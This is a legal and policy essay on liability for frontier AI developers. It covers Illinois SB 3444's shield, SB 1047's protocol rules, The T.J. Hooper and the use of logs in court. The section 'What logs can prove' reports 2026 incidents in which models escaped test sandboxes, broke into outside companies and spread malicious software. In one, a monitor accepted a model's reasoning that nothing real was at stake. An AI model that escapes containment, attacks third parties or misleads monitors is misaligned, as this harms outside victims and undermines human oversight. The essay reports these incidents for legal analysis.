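SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026, is much closer to the $1 million report. Its shield covers "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

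The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets three main conditions. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model. At release, it must also have published a transparency report that summarises its test results and what it did about the risks it found.

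The official synopsis mentions only publishing the protocol, but the bill also requires the developer to follow it, which makes the bill somewhat stronger than it first appears. However, the bill sets no minimum standard for the protocol, so a developer could promise very little, keep its promise and earn the shield. The developer has to summarise its tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. It must explain "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could answer that it will not use any. For each danger threshold, it needs to give only an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model crossed it.

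The duty to follow the protocol also ends when the developer releases the model, even though the protocol must describe how the developer will monitor it afterwards. A developer that stopped monitoring a month after release could keep its protection unless a court found that decision reckless.

Some developers would not need to publish anything new. The bill waives both documents if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must let the agency examine the developer's models and publish findings about those already released, but it need not require a model to pass any test.

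The $1 billion threshold oddly allows a developer to owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer releases an agent that destroys property on its own and injures nobody. If the damage comes to $900 million, the developer has no shield and may owe all of it. At $1 billion, the shield applies and the developer owes nothing.

The recklessness exception is therefore the main source of deterrence in the bill. In the running example, the weak process and the report together cost $1 million, plus $200 million times the chance that victims could prove recklessness. The sound process and the report together cost $41 million. The developer would choose the sound process only if victims of the weak one had more than a 20% chance of proving recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest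 battleground*, that the bill set the bar "very low" for companies and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but victims would still need evidence of what the company knew.

#### Who supported the Illinois shield

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in spring 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on policy for the company, argued that states should avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and move towards a common federal system, according to PPC Land (2026). This is a reasonable argument for uniform safety rules, but not for letting a developer that follows them owe nothing to people it carelessly harms.

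Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the shield, since reckless developers would remain liable. But Anthropic's position is consistent with its 2024 proposal, in which a weak protocol counted against a developer, whereas SB 3444 could let the same protocol protect the developer.

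Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Even Cunningham told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief for AI developers", PPC Land reported.

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the shield and had backed the bill for its other provisions, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said that some people had taken OpenAI's silence about the shield as an endorsement. This explanation is not very convincing, because the shield was the centre of the bill, which Cunningham had described as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits.

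SB 3444 did not reach a Senate vote before its deadline. It went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill's progress, *SB3444* (2026).

#### Cybersecurity safe harbours

Several states already have stronger shields for companies that suffer data breaches. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against tort claims that poor security led to a breach. To use it, the company must prove in court that it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021, but withholds it from a company that knew about a threat and did not deal with it within a reasonable time.

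A company cannot qualify for these defences by writing a weak plan and following it, because somebody else wrote the framework. It also has to keep its programme going after the product is on the market. But these defences give companies less certainty than SB 3444 does, because the parties can dispute whether a programme "reasonably conforms". A court may then have to examine the company's security in almost as much detail as in a negligence case.

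A legislature could copy the Ohio law for AI, but it would need a framework precise enough for courts to apply. The government's voluntary framework for AI risk is a poor candidate for now because, as Choi noted, it lacks agreed measures. Some proposals would instead have private certifiers decide which developers deserve a shield.

### Compensation that rises or falls with quality

Adjusted compensation starts from strict liability, but the quality of the developer's process changes the amount it pays.

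One version increases damages when the developer's safety process was poor. Doubling them would raise the weak process's expected cost to the developer from $200 million to $400 million. The sound process would still cost $140 million, and victims would receive full compensation even when the developer had been careful.

In the basic example, doubling is unnecessary because ordinary strict liability already makes the sound process $60 million cheaper. It helps when victims often fail to prove their claims. If they won only 30% of the time, the weak process would cost the developer $60 million and the sound one $70 million, so the developer would choose the weak one. Doubling would raise the cost of the weak process to $120 million, making the sound one cheaper again.

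The other version gives a discount for a good process. If the law halved damages for the sound process, that process would have an expected cost to the developer of $90 million, against $200 million for the weak one. The developer would again make the right choice. But after a $10 billion catastrophe, the victims of a careful developer would receive $5 billion and bear the rest themselves, unless insurance or a public fund covered it.

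The discount also affects whether the developer releases the model. If it expected to earn $100 million, it would release the model and make $10 million after paying for safety and expected damages. But the total expected cost is $140 million, so society would lose $40 million unless other people benefited too. Doubling damages for the weak process avoids this problem because a developer with the sound process still pays for all the harm it causes.

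The discount has some merit when a model brings large benefits that the developer can't charge for. In the example, halving damages leads to exactly the right release decision if those benefits are worth $50 million. But a legislature is unlikely to find the right discount for every model, and it would be odd to make the victims of a catastrophe fund what amounts to a subsidy for developers.

Workers' compensation laws already use increases of this kind. The basic benefits do not depend on fault, but an employer may owe more if its conduct was bad enough. Massachusetts doubles the benefits when the employer's serious and wilful misconduct caused the injury, and California increases them by half. Ohio can add between 15% and 50% of the maximum award if the employer broke a specific safety rule. Ohio's approach is easier for a court to apply, because the court only has to decide whether the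 employer broke the rule. But it gives employers no extra reason to take precautions that the rules leave out, and a new technology has few good rules.

American oil-spill law has a version of the discount. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress made companies liable for spills without proof of carelessness, but also limited what they owed. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the limit for an offshore operator was $75 million in damages, on top of all clean-up costs. A company lost this protection if it had been grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct or broken a federal safety rule. BP, which operated the well, waived the limit. The disaster caused billions of dollars in losses, so the limit would have been a very large discount, and a company that was merely careless could have kept it.

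Errors in judging the process matter under this design too. Suppose the law doubled damages for a poor process, and courts mistook a sound process for a poor one 50% of the time but never made that mistake with the thorough one. The sound process would cost the developer $190 million and the thorough one $180 million, so the developer would take too much care. This happens once the error rate passes 40%, compared with 60% under negligence. The threshold is lower here because the thorough process also reduces the compensation the developer has to pay regardless of fault.

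### Quality that matters only to punishment

Adjusted punishment can produce almost the same figures. If the developer paid full compensation in every case, and a court added $5 billion of punitive damages when the process was weak, the weak process would cost $300 million and the sound one $140 million. The practical difference is usually that punitive damages require a worse process, so a developer with the patchy process might never face them.

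This matters less if the underlying rule for compensation is strong, so punishment is useful as an addition to compensation but works poorly as a substitute for it. Under either strict liability or negligence, the patchy process would cost the developer $190 million even without punishment, more than the sound one would.

Some cybersecurity laws limit punishment instead of compensation. A 2021 Connecticut law exempts a company from punitive damages over a data breach if its security programme conforms to a recognised framework, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Its customers can still recover their losses. In 2025, Texas gave similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A legislature could reward developers for writing good protocols in the same way, and victims would lose little.

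#### The Deepwater Horizon ruling

The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers, and oil spilled for nearly three months afterwards. The federal Clean Water Act makes companies pay a civil penalty for each barrel they spill, whether or not they were careless. At the time, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel for most spills and $4,300 for those caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier found that BP's conduct qualified for the higher maximum.

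He later put the amount that counted towards the penalty at 3.19 million barrels. His finding on BP's conduct therefore raised the maximum from about $3.5 billion to about $13.7 billion. BP settled the claim in 2015 for $5.5 billion, about $2 billion more than the maximum without that finding. The case shows that a judgment about the quality of a company's conduct can change its penalty by billions of dollars without changing its duty to compensate victims.

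The BP ruling also shows how a rule about punishment can favour written policies over actual practice. Barbier found that BP had been reckless, but he did not allow punitive damages against it because precedent in his circuit required the misconduct to come from company policy or from an official with the power to make policy, and he found neither. Under a similar rule, a developer with an excellent written protocol could avoid punitive damages even if its engineers recklessly ignored it.

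#### Credit for compliance programmes

The US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges on criminal sentences, reward companies for trying to prevent crimes. A judge starts with a base fine and calculates a culpability score, which begins at five points. The involvement of senior managers, for example, adds points, and an effective compliance programme removes three.

With a base fine of $100 million and a score of five, the recommended fine is between $100 million and $200 million. If the company earns the compliance credit and its score falls to two, the range drops to between $40 million and $80 million. The company remains guilty, and the credit does not reduce what victims can recover in a civil suit. If Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer convicted of a hacking offence could ask for the same credit.

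To earn it, a company must have a written policy and, among other things, put senior people in charge, train its staff, check whether the programme works and respond to any problems it finds. The programme can still count as effective if it failed to prevent the crime, which is fair, because otherwise no convicted company could qualify. But a company loses the credit if it learns of the crime and unreasonably delays reporting it.

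The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received a reduction for an effective programme. The number is low partly because most of these organisations had no programme at all, and because prosecutors often decline to charge companies that have a good one. Still, a developer that read these figures would not spend much on safety in the hope of a smaller fine.

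#### Penalties before and after harm

Unlike damages, civil penalties can apply before any harm occurs. Suppose victims could recover nothing, and the state relied on a fine to make the developer choose the sound process. If the state could impose the fine only after a catastrophe, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, because a developer with the weak process would have only a 2% chance of paying it. If inspectors could catch the weak process half the time before anyone was hurt, a fine of just over $80 million would be enough.

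Actual penalties are much smaller. California's law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, SB 53, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That may be enough to make a company publish a document, but a developer would not spend $40 million on a sound process to avoid it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on these risks, and only state attorneys general can enforce the three laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims cannot sue under them, though they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

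### Which design rewards safety and which rewards paperwork

All four designs lead the developer to choose the sound process if courts can see what it did, but they differ when courts cannot. The table compares the developer's expected costs when courts judge the real process with its expected costs when a $1 million report can make any process look good. The adjusted designs assume strict liability for compensation, and the punishment is $5 billion in punitive damages.

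| Design | Courts judge the real process: weak / sound | A report is enough: weak / sound | What victims of a careful developer receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of fault | $200m / $40m | $1m / $41m | Nothing |
| Shield | $200m / $40m | $1m / $41m | Nothing |
| Double damages for a poor process | $400m / $140m | $201m / $141m | $10 billion |
| Half damages for a good process | $200m / $90m | $101m / $91m | $5 billion |
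| Punitive damages for a poor process | $300m / $140m | $201m / $141m | $10 billion |

Paperwork does the most harm when it can remove all of a developer's liability. If a report can only prevent an increase in damages, the developer still pays for the harm and has a reason to reduce it. Discounts are riskier, because halving damages in exchange for a report leaves the sound process only $10 million cheaper than the weak one, and a discount of more than 60% would make the weak process cheaper.

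On these figures, a developer can fool a court as easily under the evidence design as under the shield. In practice it should be harder under the evidence design, because the victims' lawyers can question engineers, read internal messages and argue that a polished protocol meant little. Under a shield like the one in SB 3444, much of that evidence would be irrelevant unless it showed recklessness. The Ohio law falls somewhere in between, since a company must prove that it both wrote a programme and complied with it.

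The best protection against safety processes that exist only on paper is therefore to require full compensation in every case, with higher damages from developers whose processes were poor. But developers may then hold back models whose benefits go mostly to other people, which is the main drawback of strict liability. A legislature that considers this drawback too serious has good reason to prefer the evidence design to a shield, unless it can write conditions that a developer could meet only by being careful.

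Such conditions are hard to write even when nobody is trying to cheat. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident serious enough to keep someone off work. That record measured injuries to workers and was a poor measure of how well the crew could control a dangerous well. A discount based on it would have gone to this rig, even though the people in charge misread the pressure test that same day that should have warned them of the blowout.

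## Writing the standard of care for a safety protocol

If judges are to treat the quality of a safety protocol as evidence of fault, they need to know what a good protocol contains and what to compare a developer's protocol with. The most detailed American answer is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), as passed in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but the state laws that followed contain no comparable instructions for judges.

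### What SB 1047 required a protocol to contain

Under section 22603, a developer needed a written protocol before it began training a model that the bill covered. The protocol had to:

- specify protections and procedures that would, if they worked as planned, amount to reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm;
- set out a careful testing procedure for finding out whether the model, or any copy or modified version of it, posed such a risk;
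- explain how the tests allowed for changes that people might make after training, and for the chance that someone might use the model to modify or build another dangerous one;
- describe when the developer would shut down training and every copy of the model under its control;
- describe how the developer would put its safeguards into effect, meet its other duties under the bill and change the protocol;
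- state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had followed them.

The rule about checkable wording would probably have helped courts most. Instead of promising "appropriate" testing, a developer would have had to promise something checkable, such as testing every model's ability to attack industrial control systems and withholding any model above a stated score. The developer would still have chosen the tests and the score. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill left developers free to decide how to prevent critical harm.

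Besides writing and following a protocol, the developer had to take any other appropriate measures that reasonable care required, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It had to review the protocol every year in light of the model's abilities and industry best practice. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement that assessed, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. After a catastrophe, that statement would have been valuable evidence, because the company's lawyers would have had to explain whether the company had missed the protocol's weakness or had seen it and carried on.

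### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The bill set a stricter rule before it adopted the language of negligence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June 2024 version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to identify tests sufficient to give that assurance.

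The final wording changed the June standard from how confident a developer could be about the result to how it behaved. Suppose the best available tests cannot show whether a model could help someone disable a power grid. Under the June wording, a developer that planned to run all of them might still have lacked a lawful protocol, because no test could provide the required assurance. Under the final wording, its protocol could have been lawful because it was doing what a careful developer would do.

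The change to "reasonable care" also made cost relevant. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, and that level does not fall because further checks are expensive. If an official had read "reasonable assurance" to require a chance of catastrophe below 0.9%, the developer in the running example would have needed the thorough process, which the Hand formula does not require. Under reasonable care, the developer could have argued that the extra precautions cost more than they were worth. Courts also have long experience with "reasonable care", but they would have had to work out what "reasonable assurance" meant for an AI model.

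But the amendment changed the rules for the safety protocol more than the rules for release. Both versions prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The developer with the inconclusive tests might therefore have had an adequate protocol and still have been barred from releasing the model.

### How a court would have judged reasonable care

The instructions to judges are in section 22606, which deals with enforcement. In deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, a court had to treat four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive":

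1. The quality of the developer's safety and security protocol.
2. How faithfully the developer implemented and followed the protocol.
3. Whether the protocol, both as written and as carried out, was worse than, similar to or better than those of companies with "comparably powerful models".
4. How well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed its model's risks of critical harm.

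The list applied to suits by the state attorney general. Victims would have sued under ordinary negligence law, which the bill left intact, though a judge in such a case could have used the list as a guide.

The references to quality are circular on their own. Section 22603 required protections that amounted to reasonable care, and section 22606 made the quality of the protocol evidence of reasonable care. To avoid this circularity, a court would have to compare the protocol with something else, such as rivals' protocols or the size of the danger.

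Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that negligence law may discourage companies from studying or recording the dangers of their models, because victims could later use those records in court. They suggest that legislatures require such records, count them as evidence of care, or use strict liability for some risks. SB 1047 would have done the first two. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and courts would have counted rigorous work in a developer's favor. Companies would still have had some reason to avoid keeping records, because a careful record of a danger they then ignored would be strong evidence against them.

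### The developer's own promises

A developer's own published protocol is the easiest standard for a court to apply. The court has to determine only what the company promised and whether it kept the promise, and the company can hardly complain that it didn't know the standard.

The main objection is that developers would then promise very little. Suppose an ambitious developer promises the thorough process but carries out only the sound one, while a modest developer promises the weak process and carries it out perfectly. If developers were liable only for breaking their promises, the ambitious developer would expect to pay $140 million, including $100 million in damages, and the modest one would pay nothing. If a court correctly applied the Hand formula instead, the ambitious developer would pay only the $40 million cost of its process, and the modest one would expect to pay $200 million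 in damages.

A developer may write a weak protocol in good faith. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies keenest to release their models may be those that judge them safest, "however irrationally". Such a company would probably also write the lightest protocol, believing it to be enough. If liability depended only on whether a developer had followed its own protocol, the rule would favour the developer with the worst judgment of risk.

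Supporters of SB 1047's approach can reply that a court would also consider the quality of the protocol, how the developer compared with its rivals, and how well it had managed the danger. A developer that promised little would probably fail on all three counts, so it could not escape liability that way.

This reply works for promises below reasonable care, but developers would still have an incentive not to promise more than reasonable care. Suppose a developer intends to carry out the sound process. If its protocol promised only that process, a court would find fault with it 10% of the time. If the protocol promised the thorough process, the broken promise might raise the figure to 40%, adding $30 million to the developer's expected damages. The developer would still carry out the sound process, because the weak one would cost it more, but it would avoid promising anything more thorough.

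When companies keep their aims private, the public loses the pressure that published commitments can put on competitors. A statute could reduce this problem by counting a broken commitment against a company only if the breach exposed people to more danger than reasonable care allows. American courts already come close to this, since they usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence but not as the legal standard. SB 1047's phrase "relevant but not conclusive" would have allowed the same approach, but judges might have applied it inconsistently.

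### Rivals' practice and *The T.J. Hooper*

Comparing a developer's safety protocol with those of its rivals keeps the developer from setting its own standard of care, but it lets the industry set the standard instead. Learned Hand considered this problem 15 years before he wrote the opinion that introduced the Hand formula.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and each lost a barge. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers, with which they could have heard weather warnings in time to take shelter (Hand 1932, *The T. J. Hooper*). The only sets on board belonged to crew members, and none worked. Four other tows had gone to a sheltered anchorage that afternoon, after at least some of their masters learned of the forecast.

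Hand upheld the finding, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available new devices. The passage containing that line made the case famous, and Whitney includes it in *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridged version for economics students. What an industry usually does is good evidence of what is reasonable, but it is never the final measure, and Hand wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required."

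If every AI developer left out a cheap and effective safeguard, each could therefore be found negligent, and none could defend itself by showing that the others had left it out too.

Hand found no industry custom for or against radios, so the case is somewhat less dramatic than its reputation. Only one company supplied radios to its tugs as a general practice, and the others relied on their crews to provide them, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all". Because some had thought a radio necessary, Hand concluded that the court could at least say they were right and the others too slack. This narrower point may be more useful for AI, because a victim need not persuade a judge that an entire industry is wrong if a single developer already takes the missing precaution.

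The standard also depends on which rivals the court looks at. Suppose there are several developers like the one in the running example, and a court finds fault only with a process worse than the industry's usual one. If all the others use the weak process, a developer that does the same pays no damages, while the sound process would cost it $40 million. If all the others use the sound process, the weak one would cost it $200 million in expected damages. The industry could settle on either process, and the rule would not move it from the weak one to the sound one. If the court instead compared each developer with its most careful rival, a single company that adopted the sound process would give all the others a reason to follow. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide for itself whether to use the average rival or the best one.

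Comparing developers has other limits. A developer whose model is well ahead of the rest has no rivals with "comparably powerful models", and people may understand that model's dangers least. Published protocols leave out confidential details, so a court might have to obtain documents from the defendant's competitors to learn what those companies actually did. Expert witnesses would often come from the same small field as the defendant's staff, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that these witnesses would always be independent enough.

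Hand's reasoning fits some precautions better than others. A radio was cheap, reliable and already for sale. Developers can already take similar precautions, such as keeping test records or writing down when to halt a release. But a court that blamed them for lacking a safeguard that still needs years of research would be applying something closer to strict liability.

### Official guidance

Guidance from a public body could provide a standard that developers did not write themselves. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US AI Safety Institute, among others. The federal government renamed the Safety Institute and changed its mission in 2025, less than a year after the legislature passed the bill, so a statute that relies on a named agency may soon be out of date.

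*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary guidance already has legal force through negligence law. It starts from *The T.J. Hooper*, a case in which reasonable practice mattered more than common practice. It then argues that NIST's framework for managing AI risk describes reasonable practice, because NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for even-handedness. A NIST document that applies the framework to generative AI suggests that companies "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system with unacceptable risks. Many leading developers appeared to have no such plan, even though they had publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The paper concludes that these companies may already be breaching their duty of care.

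A plan to halt is a good example for their purpose, since it costs little and could prevent a great deal of harm. A victim's lawyer could show the guidance to a jury. But Kierans and colleagues move too quickly from what NIST recommends to what reasonable care requires. The NIST document suggests about 200 actions, and a careful company might sensibly leave some of them out. Victims would also still have to show that a plan would have made a difference, although Kierans and colleagues suggest at one point that a company without one would be liable for whatever happened next.

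NIST's suggestion also leaves open which risks are unacceptable and who decides. A developer could satisfy it with one vague paragraph. Choi writes more generally in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that much about the framework "remains underdetermined". Kierans and colleagues partly agree. They say that neither NIST document offers a clear template for governance in frontier AI development, and they want NIST to add one that draws on nuclear safety. They warn against copying the system Japan had before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, under which companies complied with formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. More detailed guidance would help courts, but it could encourage the same habit if developers came to believe that completing the template was enough.

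The American Law Institute, the body of lawyers and judges that publishes the Restatements, is preparing guidance for judges on liability for physical harm from AI. Geistfeld, who leads the project with Ramakrishnan, explains in the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there are too few court decisions to restate. The institute therefore chose to write principles, which can recommend rules that courts have not yet adopted. It scheduled a meeting of advisers on a draft for 26 June 2026, according to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would be free to ignore the principles, but many would probably consult them because there are so few precedents.

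### Weighing cost against risk directly

All these standards are substitutes for the Hand formula. A court that applies the formula directly does not have to rely on what the developer promised, what its rivals did or what an agency recommended. It can find the developer negligent even if the developer perfectly followed its own modest protocol, or if the whole industry uses the same weak process.

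The difficulty is that the court has to know something about the numbers. Ball observes in *How Should AI Liability Work* (Hyperdimensional) that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, adds that a court sets the standard only after people have been hurt, and that judges and juries are not experts. It imagines a juror trying to decide whether a company acted reasonably in choosing its tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was young and disorderly.

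Fathom has an interest in this argument, since its proposal would give private experts much of the work. The concern is still serious, but it applies mainly to close cases. In the running example, a jury could underestimate the benefit of the sound process by half and still see that the process was worth its cost. Hand did no arithmetic in *The T.J. Hooper*; it was enough for him that a radio cost little and gave great protection.

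A legislature could therefore make the test whether a developer's precautions were adequate given their cost and the risk, and treat the protocol, rivals' practice and official guidance as evidence of whether the developer met it. SB 1047 nearly did this. Its list of factors covered how the developer managed risk but not the cost of precautions, which a court could have considered only by interpreting the word "reasonable". A new bill could add cost to the list and tell courts to look at the best practice among rivals rather than the usual one.

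### What state laws require, and what a breach proves

The remaining standard is breach of a safety statute, and three states have now enacted one. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York has amended its RAISE Act to resemble it. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

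The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows what the template requires. From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety protocol, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, its security for unreleased models and its response to incidents. The developer must also explain how it uses existing standards and best practices, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, such as a model that evades oversight.

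A developer can cover all ten topics without committing itself to much, because the law does not say how low a danger threshold must be or how strong a safeguard. SB 1047 was more demanding on these points:

| | SB 1047 as passed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality of the protocol | Protections that would amount to reasonable care | None, beyond describing the developer's approach to each topic |
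| Wording | Objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check | No similar rule |
| Shutdown | The protocol must say when the developer would shut a model down | Not one of the ten topics |
| Fine for breaking the protocol | Only after harm or when danger is imminent | At any time, up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2028 |
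| Victims' existing right to sue | Preserved | Preserved |

Victims cannot sue under the Illinois law itself, but they can offer a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred.

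States differ on how much a violation proves. In Illinois, breaking a safety law is evidence of carelessness that a jury can weigh against other evidence. California courts presume carelessness, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. In New York, breaking a statute that imposes a specific duty can settle the question of carelessness by itself. A developer would probably argue that legislators who refused victims a right to sue did not want the law to decide private cases. That argument may persuade some judges to treat the violation as ordinary evidence, but it is a weak reason to keep the violation from the jury altogether.

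It also matters how closely the violation is connected to the harm. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to attack industrial control systems, and the developer skips the test before releasing the model that a criminal uses against a city's water plant. That violation is closely connected to the residents' illness. If the developer had only published its framework a month late, the residents could prove a violation but would struggle to connect it to the attack.

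The duty to follow one's own framework therefore gives victims their most useful evidence, but it also revives the objection that developers gain by promising less. A developer that promised a specific test and skipped it has broken the law, while one that never promised the test has not. In a state where a violation settles the question of breach, the first developer could lose automatically, while the second could still argue that it had been careful. A legislature that keeps this duty should say that breaking a framework is evidence of carelessness, not conclusive proof. It should also require frameworks to be worded so that compliance can be checked, as SB 1047 did.

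Following the law doesn't protect the modest developer completely. Unless a legislature provides otherwise, courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, so victims could still argue that the framework promised too little. Under the new Illinois audit requirement, an independent auditor must report each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and must assess its internal controls. The developer must publish the report with confidential details removed. Victims will therefore have an expert's opinion on whether the developer kept its promises, but the auditor does not have to say whether those promises were good enough.

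## Judging a safety process after a catastrophe

A court can learn from an auditor's report whether a developer kept its promises. But to decide whether the safety process was good enough, a judge or jury has to reconstruct choices that the developer's staff made months or years earlier. Most of the evidence will come from the developer's own files, and everyone in the courtroom will know that the choices ended in disaster.

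### Reconstructing what the developer did

The victims' lawyers would first need the protocol that was in force when the developer made the disputed choice, often the decision to release the model. Identifying that protocol can take some work. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and two months later it issued a new version of the policy. A lawsuit over a model released that winter might involve the framework and both versions of the policy.

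Earlier drafts of a safety framework matter too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft in which xAI set specific thresholds for its models' abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. A jury might conclude that xAI dropped them because its model had exceeded them. xAI may have had a good technical reason, but outsiders cannot tell without a published explanation. In a lawsuit, internal messages might settle the question.

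The lawyers would then compare the protocol with what the company did. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document reporting test results, although it had promised to share those results. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, so victims can examine much more than the company has published. In a report on catastrophic risk, for example, Anthropic lists several kinds of monitoring, including automatic checks on internal use of its coding tool, and redacts one appendix. Victims could ask for the monitoring records and the unredacted appendix. A judge would probably protect trade secrets by limiting who could read them.

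Developers may try to keep their own investigations private by having lawyers commission them, but this does not always work. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court made the bank hand over a security firm's report on the breach, because the bank would have ordered a similar report even without a lawsuit.

### What logs can prove

AI incidents in 2026 suggest how hard the developer's records would be to interpret. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test and break into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the break-ins, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI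 models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with the outside firm that had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

By September, Anthropic had revised both the number of incidents and its explanation. Its first search had missed some transcripts (records of a model's actions and written reasoning) that revealed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

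In July, Anthropic had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. The company now thought this reasoning was biased. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers reran parts of the task with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

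Anthropic conceded that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Logs are therefore much better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A jury reading the same transcript could wrongly accept that reasoning too.

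This is a problem for *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), which proposes that courts examine how an AI system operates and treat its features as evidence about the people responsible for it. The system's pursuit of goals would be evidence about their intent, its predictions about their foresight, and its safety architecture about whether they met the standard of care. The safety architecture could be useful evidence when a developer's staff left few records, because a missing safeguard is visible in the system itself. Inferring intent from a model's behaviour is riskier, since even the model's developer may at first misread that behaviour.

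Anthropic's correction also shows why victims should not have to rely on a developer's investigation of itself. Anthropic revised its account within six weeks, but a developer facing billions of dollars in damages would have less reason to keep investigating. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. A court could order similar access for the victims' experts.

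### What the developer could have known

Once the court knows what happened, it compares the developer's conduct with the standard of care, using considerations like those listed in SB 1047. It must judge that conduct by what a reasonable developer could have known at the time. Failing to foresee the exact sequence of events generally does not excuse a developer that should have foreseen harm of that general kind.

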